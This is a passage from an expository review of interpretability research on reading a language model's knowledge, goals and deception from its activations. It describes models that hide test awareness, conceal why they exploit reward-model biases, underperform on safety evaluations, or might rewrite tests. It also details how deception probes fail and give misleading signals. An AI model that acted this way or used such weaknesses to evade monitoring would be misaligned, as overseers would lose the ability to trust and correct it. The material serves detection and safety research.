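Another approach trains a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. In one demonstration from *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers gave this second model, the oracle, the activations of a Taboo model at the start of its reply. The oracle named the secret word, "tree", and described what the Taboo model was trying to do. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a persona inside the original model to reveal what that model knows, in the hope that the model has better access to its own states than an outside reader has.

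An activation oracle comes close to the reporter Christiano and colleagues imagined, and has the same training problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the standard recipe. The oracle learns to answer questions about conversations, do yes-or-no classification tasks, and predict the text just before or after the point where the activations were recorded. Researchers know the answers in all three cases because they have the text. The proposed improvements include better conversations, activations from several layers and positions, and text the model wrote itself. These could make an oracle more accurate, but they don't provide training answers that people don't already know.

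In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simply rephrasing a question moved scores by up to 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently made things up. When asked about a model's reply to a question on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a rationale about memorable brand names. Such inventions are hard to spot because the question gives the oracle a cue about what a plausible answer would be.

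### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who were at Anthropic, wanted a method that needs no questions or known answers. A natural language autoencoder has two modules, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes the activations at one token and writes a description of them. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training reduces the average of

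‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original list of activations and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the description as input and the original activations as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

The result is reported as the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstructor's error to the error from always guessing the average activations. If the reconstructor's error is 0.15 and guessing the average gives an error of 0.50, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

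This loss doesn't require the description to make sense. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received activations in place of a word. So the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be attending to at the end of each one. They then trained both modules on these guesses. After this warm start, the modules explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised that to between 60% and 80%.

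#### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the autoencoders in its safety checks before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before any plausible cue appeared in the prompt. This suggested that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. The researchers looked for such examples and found them.

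In another case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported the same explanation. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

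The audit also looked for cases where the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions showed this suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of coding problems and under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

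Nobody can check directly what the model suspected, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect its suspicion. More realistic prompts lowered the measured suspicion or left it unchanged, and steering the activations towards or away from awareness of testing moved it in the expected direction. This is decent evidence that the measure tracks something real. The percentages mean little, though, because the researchers counted a run as suspicious if any of 50 sampled tokens had a description that mentioned a test, so sampling more tokens would tend to raise the figure. In one test, about blackmail, the autoencoder found less suspicion than the model openly expressed.

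#### A benchmark with a planted motive

For a test with a known answer, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, which grade AI systems' answers. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. An auditing agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting the reward models' errors.

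Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The autoencoder began as a copy of the model trained on the invented documents, but its own training did not include them.

This improves the success rate at least fourfold, but the agents still failed in about six runs out of seven. They also had help that a real auditor might not get, because earlier work had shown which layer contained a feature for bias in reward models, and the researchers trained the autoencoder on that layer. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the idea that linked them. Agents that could search only the pretraining documents often found the Oxford study almost at once and gained nothing from the autoencoder. Agents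 that could also search the data from later training mostly looked there, and the autoencoder raised their success rate. The autoencoder therefore helps most when a search of the data is unlikely to find the cause.

#### Can people trust the descriptions?

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text that the model has just read. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about general themes were plausible, but only 24% of claims about details were. It also tested the effect of the warm start by training two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's honest guesses and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, they explained 70% and 68% of the variance, respectively, but 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims were implausible.

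Christiano and colleagues had warned that two reporters could have almost the same training score but differ greatly in honesty. That happened here, although even the reporter given an honest start did not end up honest. Only 7.6% of its claims were plausible by the end, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that the false descriptions still quoted the last token correctly, and that token seems to carry much of the information the reconstructor needs. The small model and small training set probably made the results worse than they would be at Anthropic's scale. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the effect was noisy. They also found that claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They treat the descriptions as leads and look for confirmation elsewhere.

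Natural language autoencoders avoid one part of the original problem. Their training score doesn't depend on human answers, so it doesn't directly reward predicting what a person would believe. But it rewards any text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activations. What the words mean is largely determined by the warm start, which is based on another model's guesses. The best-supported findings in the audit also had some outside check, such as faulty training examples or a second method, and no such check is available in the vault problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some knowledge can't be described in words.

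### What a company might want, and what is left over

Several of these results resemble things companies want. Businesses that use AI want fewer false answers, and they can often find out later whether an answer was right. Mallen and colleagues suggested training a detector for insecure code on code that people can judge with confidence, then using it to check harder code written by the model. A software company could test the detector by waiting to see which vulnerabilities turn up. The detector wouldn't have to be more accurate than human reviewers, as long as it made different mistakes from theirs.

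Replies in the wrong language are an ordinary product defect, and a developer would pay to trace the cause. Natural language autoencoders suit this kind of occasional investigation better than constant monitoring because they take a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning stage for a 27-billion-parameter open model took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every token it is run on, so running it on a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

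In all of these uses, someone eventually learns the right answer. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group where Mallen worked, describes the remaining problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If a system knows things that people don't, they cannot be sure of recovering that knowledge. A company that wanted to buy a reporter for it could test the reporter only on questions whose answers the company could check, and a human simulator would pass every test. On the remaining questions, the simulator would give the answer the buyer would have reached anyway, while a direct translator would sometimes give a different one, without any proof that the buyer could follow. The translator might well look like the worse product. A developer that built the reporter in-house would have more reason to care about the difference, but no better way to detect it.

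## Can we find a model's goals and plans inside it?

Even with a truthful answer about where the diamond is, we still wouldn't know what the vault's AI system is trying to achieve. Researchers who look for this inside a model might find a goal described in the prompt, a plan for the next steps, or a lasting objective of the model's own.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass. The model has to represent this instruction to follow it, but the next prompt will contain a different one. The agent may also have a plan to open a file, change a function and rerun the test, and that plan lasts until the task is over. A lasting objective comes from training and shapes what the model does across many prompts, whatever they ask for. For example, if training had left the model with a drive towards high scores, the agent might rewrite the test instead of fixing the function.

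Safety researchers worry most about lasting goals. Open Philanthropy told applicants in 2025 that it was more interested in whether models stick to a goal from training than in whether they stick to one from the prompt. Goals in the prompt are also the easiest to find, and finding one proves little about the model's own goals. A model reading a thriller about a thief has to represent the thief's aims to predict the next page, so a representation of theft doesn't show that the model itself aims to steal.

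### Four tests

A claim to have found a goal or plan is stronger the more of these tests it passes:

1. Researchers can decode it from the activations, for example with a probe.
2. Editing it changes behaviour coherently. If researchers replace one destination with another, the agent should travel competently to the new one. If it merely stumbles, the edit may have damaged something else.
3. It holds in new situations, including ones unlike those the researchers used to find it.
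4. It predicts what the model will do better than watching the model does.

Someone who knows the prompt and has seen a model's past behaviour can often predict what it will do next. Much interpretability work does not test whether looking inside the model improves on that prediction. The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) suggested a similar standard in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, that an explanation should be more informative than just reading the prompt. This test matters most for lasting objectives, because one that affects behaviour only in rare circumstances would have no visible effect until those circumstances arose.

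### Game-playing networks

The most complete evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without anyone giving it a planning algorithm. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries some of its activations over from one step to the next.

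Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a representation of the network's plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also explained why the network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which would look like wasted moves to an observer. The plan was getting longer and better during the first few steps, and training had encouraged the network to take the extra time.

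A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network stores and builds the plan. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. They labelled 59 of these as path channels. A high number on a square in one of the "right" channels, for instance, means a box reaching that square will go right. Researchers can therefore read the plan off the grids without training a probe.

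To check the labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps but let them respond to the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Group size doesn't explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the rate by 41.3%.

They also edited the channels to change the network's next move. Over 10,000 moves, editing the channels for boxes worked 86.3% of the time. Editing the channels for the player's own path worked only 53.2% of the time, because those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. The equivalent edits using probes worked 82.5% of the time for boxes and 20.7% for the player's path.

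The network's weights show how the plan forms. Some weights start short paths beside the boxes and the targets. Others extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can form. If two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

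This understanding carried over to at least one new situation. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, and its paths tended to fade on larger ones. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which let it solve a 40×40 level. They also found the same kinds of structure in four other networks they trained separately.

This is about the best evidence the field has of a plan inside a network. But nobody had to discover an unknown goal, because the designers had rewarded the network for putting boxes on targets.

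#### Look-ahead in chess

Chess programs normally look ahead by trying out sequences of moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues asked whether the network inside one such program, Leela Chess Zero, also looks ahead on its own when it proposes a move. They chose tactical puzzles that the network solves, each with a single best line that is hard to find without looking ahead.

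They mainly used activation patching. They copied the activations for one square from an altered version of the position into the original, then measured how far the odds of the correct move fell. The effect was unusually large for squares where future moves in the best line would land. A simple probe could also identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues did not work out the algorithm behind this or test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers alternative lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

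In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), other researchers applied Jenner and colleagues' tests to puzzles where the network finds the right move partway through its layers but drops it before the end. They concluded that preferences learned in training had overridden the look-ahead. Someone who had read the look-ahead correctly would still have predicted the wrong move, so an auditor who finds a planning mechanism also has to show that it controls what the model does.

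#### Two goals in a maze

The maze agent comes closer to having a lasting objective. Researchers trained it to reach a piece of cheese that was always in or near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Training had rewarded both habits equally, so the reward alone could not determine which one the agent would learn.

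In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found eleven channels that track where the cheese is. By editing these channels, they could steer the agent towards places they chose, though not reliably. They concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on context, and that its goal representations are redundant and distributed. The channels accounted for only one of those goals, reaching the cheese. Researchers had discovered the agent's attraction to the corner by moving the cheese and observing its behaviour.

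### Plans in language models

Language models write one token at a time, so a model might not plan beyond the next token. Anthropic tested this on rhyming couplets in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The researchers broke the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku into interpretable features and traced how these influenced one another and the output. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the AI platform Hugging Face, lists this poetry study among earlier claims to have read a model's mind.

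In one example, the first line ended with "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model then wrote a seven-word line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that led up to "green". Each time, the whole line changed to suit the new ending, which is good evidence that the model had picked the rhyme in advance. But the plan covered only one line of verse, and the prompt had set the task.

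#### The J-space

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for reading concepts that a model is using but has not written down. The method is the part of the paper that matters for finding a model's goals. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) connected the work with the debate over machine consciousness, but noted that Anthropic had not shown that Claude feels anything.

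The J-lens assigns each word in the model's vocabulary a direction in the activations, based on how that direction tends to affect what the model writes later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

J = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much the last layer changes when the earlier activations change slightly. The average covers many pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J and use the model's output step to turn the result into a score for each word.

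Suppose an early layer represents "rabbit" with its first number, while the last layer represents "table" with its first number and "rabbit" with its second. If h is (3, 0), the logit lens decodes it as if it came from the last layer and outputs "table". If the layers in between typically double the first number and move it to second place, J turns (3, 0) into (0, 6), so the J-lens outputs "rabbit".

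The J-space consists of the activations you can make by combining a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, but has a large effect on what the model can report. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

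*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the same test across 14 categories. Swapping the word directions put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. The researchers then split the model's full representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside held only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest. Some effect on reports was to be expected because the lens selects directions for their effect on words, so the size of the gap is more informative than the existence of an effect.

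The J-lens also picks up intermediate steps. The researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through copying the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither number appeared in the output. When the researchers suppressed the model's J-space, it still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning.

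Anthropic then looked for signs of intent. In alignment tests, the lens's readouts included "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's output mentioned neither. Sometimes they included "fake" or "fictional", as though the model had recognised a test, and removing those representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. The readouts also included "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit biases in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code.

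These readouts are the closest that work on large models has come to finding a lasting objective, but the researchers had planted the tendencies in the two trained models. Nobody appears to have found a lasting objective in a frontier model except where researchers had put it there. A list of words also doesn't show who is doing what to whom. "Trick" might mean that the model intends to trick someone, or that it has noticed someone else's trick. The basic lens reads only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

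### Does a goal have to be in one place?

A model's goal may not be located anywhere inside it. The model could have thousands of separate habits that together push towards one outcome, with no activation that represents the outcome. Its goal would then be a disposition, a fact about how it tends to behave. Open Philanthropy described goal-directed misbehaviour as actions that serve some goal at several points in time or across variations in the situation, which doesn't require the model to represent the goal.

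The Sokoban network is partly like this. Its activations contain the positions of the targets and the routes to them, but Taufeeque and colleagues did not need to find a number that means "put boxes on targets". That aim comes from the weights, which start paths at the targets and extend them back towards the boxes. Someone who knows the rules of Sokoban can easily recognise the aim, but an investigator who didn't know what the network had learned to do would have to infer it from how the paths grow.

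One of the J-space experiments suggests that language models can also act on information that the lens doesn't show. When researchers asked the model to continue a passage that called for the past tense, it used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the readouts. When they asked it when the events took place, "past" did appear. An objective that worked in the same automatic way as the tense did in the first task could influence every answer without showing up in the J-space.

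One reply is that safety may only require finding something inside the model that researchers can adjust to change its behaviour, whether or not it counts as a goal. Anthropic tried this with a method it calls counterfactual reflection training, which trains a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupts it and asks it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations without any interruption, although the training did not directly target that behaviour. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the model's J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

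This handle worked partly because the researchers had chosen the principles and knew which situations to check. With an unknown objective, they would have to find out what to adjust and where to look for the effect. They could not necessarily learn this from a good reading, since Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for detecting a concept is rarely the best one for changing behaviour. Even if the handle worked in every situation they tried, they would have to guess whether it worked in situations they hadn't thought of.

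### Can people read the individual neurons?

If a goal is spread across a network, finding it may depend on how many of the network's parts people can interpret. The natural parts to examine are neurons, the units inside the module that transforms each token's activations. Researchers had mostly given up on interpreting neurons one at a time because they thought a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons, a phenomenon called superposition.

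In autumn 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this was largely a misreading. Cammarata had helped pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire. A famous neuron in an image model had responded to both cats and cars, and according to Cammarata, it was detecting a V shape that both have. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image classifier behind much of the early evidence, using later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. In the last layer, where almost no neurons had been interpretable, 99% to 100% were interpretable after retraining.

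Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons branching out as they learn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

The essay also covers Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves, and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started, using weaker tools on an older model, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The new figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

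Other interpretability researchers were less impressed, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Christopher Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay would give people outside the field unrealistic ideas about it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting, but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. His team had already announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems it could solve directly.

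Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be right because they measure different things. Someone could label nearly every component on a circuit board and still be unable to explain what the board does. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and a model would probably represent a lasting goal as a combination of neurons.

#### The technical follow-ups

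In November, Goodfire published more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert modules of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also found that most neurons have a single role, or one that matters far more than the rest, though some have several unrelated roles.

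They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given only a neuron's description, another model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because if a neuron responds to Colorado, few random passages will be about Colorado. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

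Two researchers at Anthropic reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks incoherent if judged by its inputs, but its output is the same each time. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact, so information can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

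The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether this helps with safety. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden. Selected neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The comparison works when someone has a clean earlier version of the model. It would be harder to use on an objective that formed gradually during the original training, because there may be no clean version.

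testingthewaters wanted to know which texts Goodfire had used, and suggested trying neuron descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish and invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. These would be better tests for safety purposes than ordinary text, because the worry is about what a model does in circumstances that nobody has checked.

### What a buyer might want

Businesses that run AI agents have commercial reasons to want some of this information. The J-lens showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 detecting a bug in code and identifying suspicious search results as a prompt injection (text planted to hijack an agent). A company might pay for an alarm based on either signal. It might also want to see a destructive step in an agent's plan before the agent takes it, or to check after hours of work that the agent's internal state still represents the task it was given.

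All of these uses involve goals in the prompt or plans for the coming steps, and they compete with simpler precautions, such as having an agent write out its plan, work on copies of files and ask permission before deleting anything. A developer has more use for a general ability to read its models. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire.

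No outside customer appears to have asked anyone to search a model for lasting objectives. Businesses care whether an agent completes its assigned task, and they usually limit what it can access, so an objective it could pursue only with more access would cause them no trouble today.

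## Can a model's internal activity reveal that it is deceiving us?

A model with a hidden objective would probably have to mislead someone about it eventually. A detector that flagged the misleading statement could warn people before anyone had found the objective.

### What a detector has to tell apart

Suppose a customer service model writes "Your refund went out yesterday", but no refund has gone out. If the model had read records showing no refund and wrote this to get rid of the customer, it was deceiving them. If the records wrongly showed a refund, it made an honest mistake. If the customer had asked for a scene set in a dishonest shop, it was playing a part, and if it was explaining how such shops stall their victims, it was quoting a lie. The sentence is the same in all four cases, so a white-box detector has to pick up a difference in the model's internal state as it wrote.

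Most experiments ignore intent and look for lies, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. To find out what the model believes, researchers ask it the same question when it has no reason to lie. If it answers correctly in that case but wrongly under pressure, they label the wrong answer a lie. This method rules out most honest mistakes, but it misses deception that involves no false statement, such as failing a test on purpose.

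Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, a narrower category in which a model systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve some outcome. They borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect fools predators just by how it looks, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. Models can learn the opossum's kind of deception. In one experiment, a model that summarised loan applications was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities but penalised for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been hiding its bias, or may just have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Developers can measure a habit and train it away, but a strategic deceiver might behave well whenever they tested it.

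### Apollo Research's probe

The best-known deception probe comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained it on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the probe with logistic regression on the activations after layer 22.

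The first step in this recipe is to collect examples, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The researchers then paste in the same reply after both versions, such as a fact about the blue whale. Because the replies are identical, the probe can only distinguish the two cases by the instruction's effect on the model's activations. The recipe also leaves out the last five tokens, so the blue whale example stops at "The blue whale is the", before the sentence becomes true or false.

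The probe scores each token, and a response's score is the average of its tokens' scores. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers run the probe on replies to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and choose the score that only 1% of those replies exceed.

The last step is to test the probe on situations unlike the training examples. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) points out that Apollo trained its probe on instructed deception but tested it on scenarios where the model deceived spontaneously. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. Company policy forbids trading on the tip, and if the bot does so anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information. Other tests covered characters with a motive to deceive and models that deliberately did badly on safety evaluations.

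Researchers often summarise such results with AUROC, a ranking score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Apollo's probe scored above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and deliberate underperformance. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversation, it reportedly detected 96% of deceptive responses on the role-playing test.

The recall figure was too high. When the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study for *Did you lie?*, it found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the ordinary replies, instead of from each reply's average. This can make the threshold too low when replies differ in length. For example, if 95 replies of 1,000 tokens have low scores and five replies of 10 tokens have high scores, the short replies supply only 50 of the 95,050 tokens. A threshold that 1% of tokens exceed would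 therefore fall among the long replies' scores, and all five short replies would set off the alarm, a false-positive rate of at least 5%. Correcting the threshold reduced recall on the role-playing test to 73.2%.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that recall could change a lot with small choices, such as which layer to read. Their probe also flagged some completely honest responses, and later work found that probes of this type often flag harmless fiction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried an even simpler probe, based on the difference between answering "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?". It worked only when they reversed its direction, so that a higher score meant less like "Yes", which suggests that a direction may not represent what the training question asks about.

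### What else does a probe pick up?

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to see which choices matter most. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in performance, while the layer and the set of facts accounted for under 3% each. With Apollo's default wording, the probe scored 0.984 on a test in which the model lies about itself, but only 0.374, worse than guessing, on one in which the model is pressured to contradict facts it knows. Changing the instructions to describe dishonesty under pressure raised the second score to 0.697.

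The default probe averaged 0.689 across ten datasets, and the best general probe averaged 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues concluded that organisations should decide which kind of deception worries them and choose a probe to match. That advice is sensible for a company with a known problem, but it's less helpful for auditing a model with an unknown objective, because the auditor won't know what kind of deception to expect.

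Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations usually contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses. The difficulty is finding a signal that also works for other kinds of deception.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for misleading signals by having three models play characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They compared each character's false answers with the true answers that the same model gives as an ordinary assistant. Most of the eight earlier designs they tested did reasonably well. But a probe could succeed here just by recognising the character's prompt, so the researchers pasted the true answers in after that prompt as well. The score of Apollo's probe on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

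One reason may be that the probes had learned to detect disobedience. Models normally have instructions to be honest, so lying in training often also breaks an instruction. To separate the two, von Klinski and colleagues asked for sums with the answer in square brackets. The right answer broke this instruction because it came in round brackets, while the wrong answer followed it. Apollo's probe scored 0.170, and almost every other earlier probe also rated the wrong answers as more truthful.

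The researchers then trained a new probe with added examples in which the prompt demands a false answer. It scored 0.976 on the hard version of the character test, and at least 0.900 on both versions for all three models. This is a large improvement from a fairly small change in the training data. But they added those examples to remove misleading signals they had already identified, and they expect others. On Gemma 4, one older probe passed all the tests for known misleading signals and still scored 0.171 on the character test.

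People also disagree about what a detector should flag, and no threshold can satisfy both sides. Critics of Apollo's probe complained that it flagged role-play, whereas von Klinski and colleagues want a detector to flag the flat-earther, because users see the same false claim whatever the model's reason for making it.

### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to test detectors on a wider range of lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open models produced themselves. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes several of its seven datasets, which differ in why the model lies and what it lies about:

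| Dataset | The lie |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | The model follows an instruction to deceive and gives a wrong answer |
| Convincing game | It claims the opposite of its usual description of itself |
| Harm pressure, choice | It picks a different answer from its usual one when the question sounds dangerous |
| Harm pressure, knowledge | It denies knowing the answer when a user states a harmful purpose |
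| Insider trading | It denies having used a tip |
| Gender secret | After fine-tuning, it denies knowing the user's gender |
| Soft trigger | After fine-tuning, it answers falsely when a certain kind of phrase appears |

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report that Apollo-style probes did little better than chance on most of these at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies. Denials of knowledge were the hardest. At layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on them, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Even a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a probe will flag any lies. At the middle layer, a probe with the same training scored 0.936 and ranked the lies above most of the honest answers in that dataset, but it flagged none of the 139 lies because they all scored below the threshold from ordinary conversation.

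Even the good ranking might come from the wording, since nearly all the lies are denials and most honest answers aren't. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer". Llama gave 78 that were lies and 112 that were honest. To separate the lies from the honest replies, they looked for a direction in the activations that tracks whether the model knows an answer. They wrote 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private details of real places. They then pasted the same denial after each question and compared the average activations for the two sets.

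The resulting direction scored 0.793 on Llama's identical replies, while about 97.5% of random directions scored below 0.733. It also beat random directions on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test. This is modest evidence that activations can distinguish a lie from an honest statement with the same words. It isn't conclusive because the two groups of replies answered different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the topics.

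Al Zami and colleagues also set the threshold separately for each dataset, so that it flagged 1% of that dataset's honest answers. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

*Rift* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A probe trained on Qwen also detected deception in two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. The dimensions of one model's activations don't match those of another, so the method describes each activation by its similarity to 48 shared reference points. The probe also worked across languages and different ways of prompting a lie. These results suggest that prompted lies share an internal pattern, but they don't establish that the pattern appears when a model has learned to lie in training.

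### Can reading the text do as well?

*Did you lie?* compared white-box and black-box detectors on the same tasks. The white-box detectors were two probes, Apollo's and a new one that reads the model's activations when it answers the question "did you lie in the last message?" One black-box method asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a statement and measures how likely it is to answer yes to each. The other gives a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, the conversation and the model's written reasoning, but not the prompt that told the model to lie.

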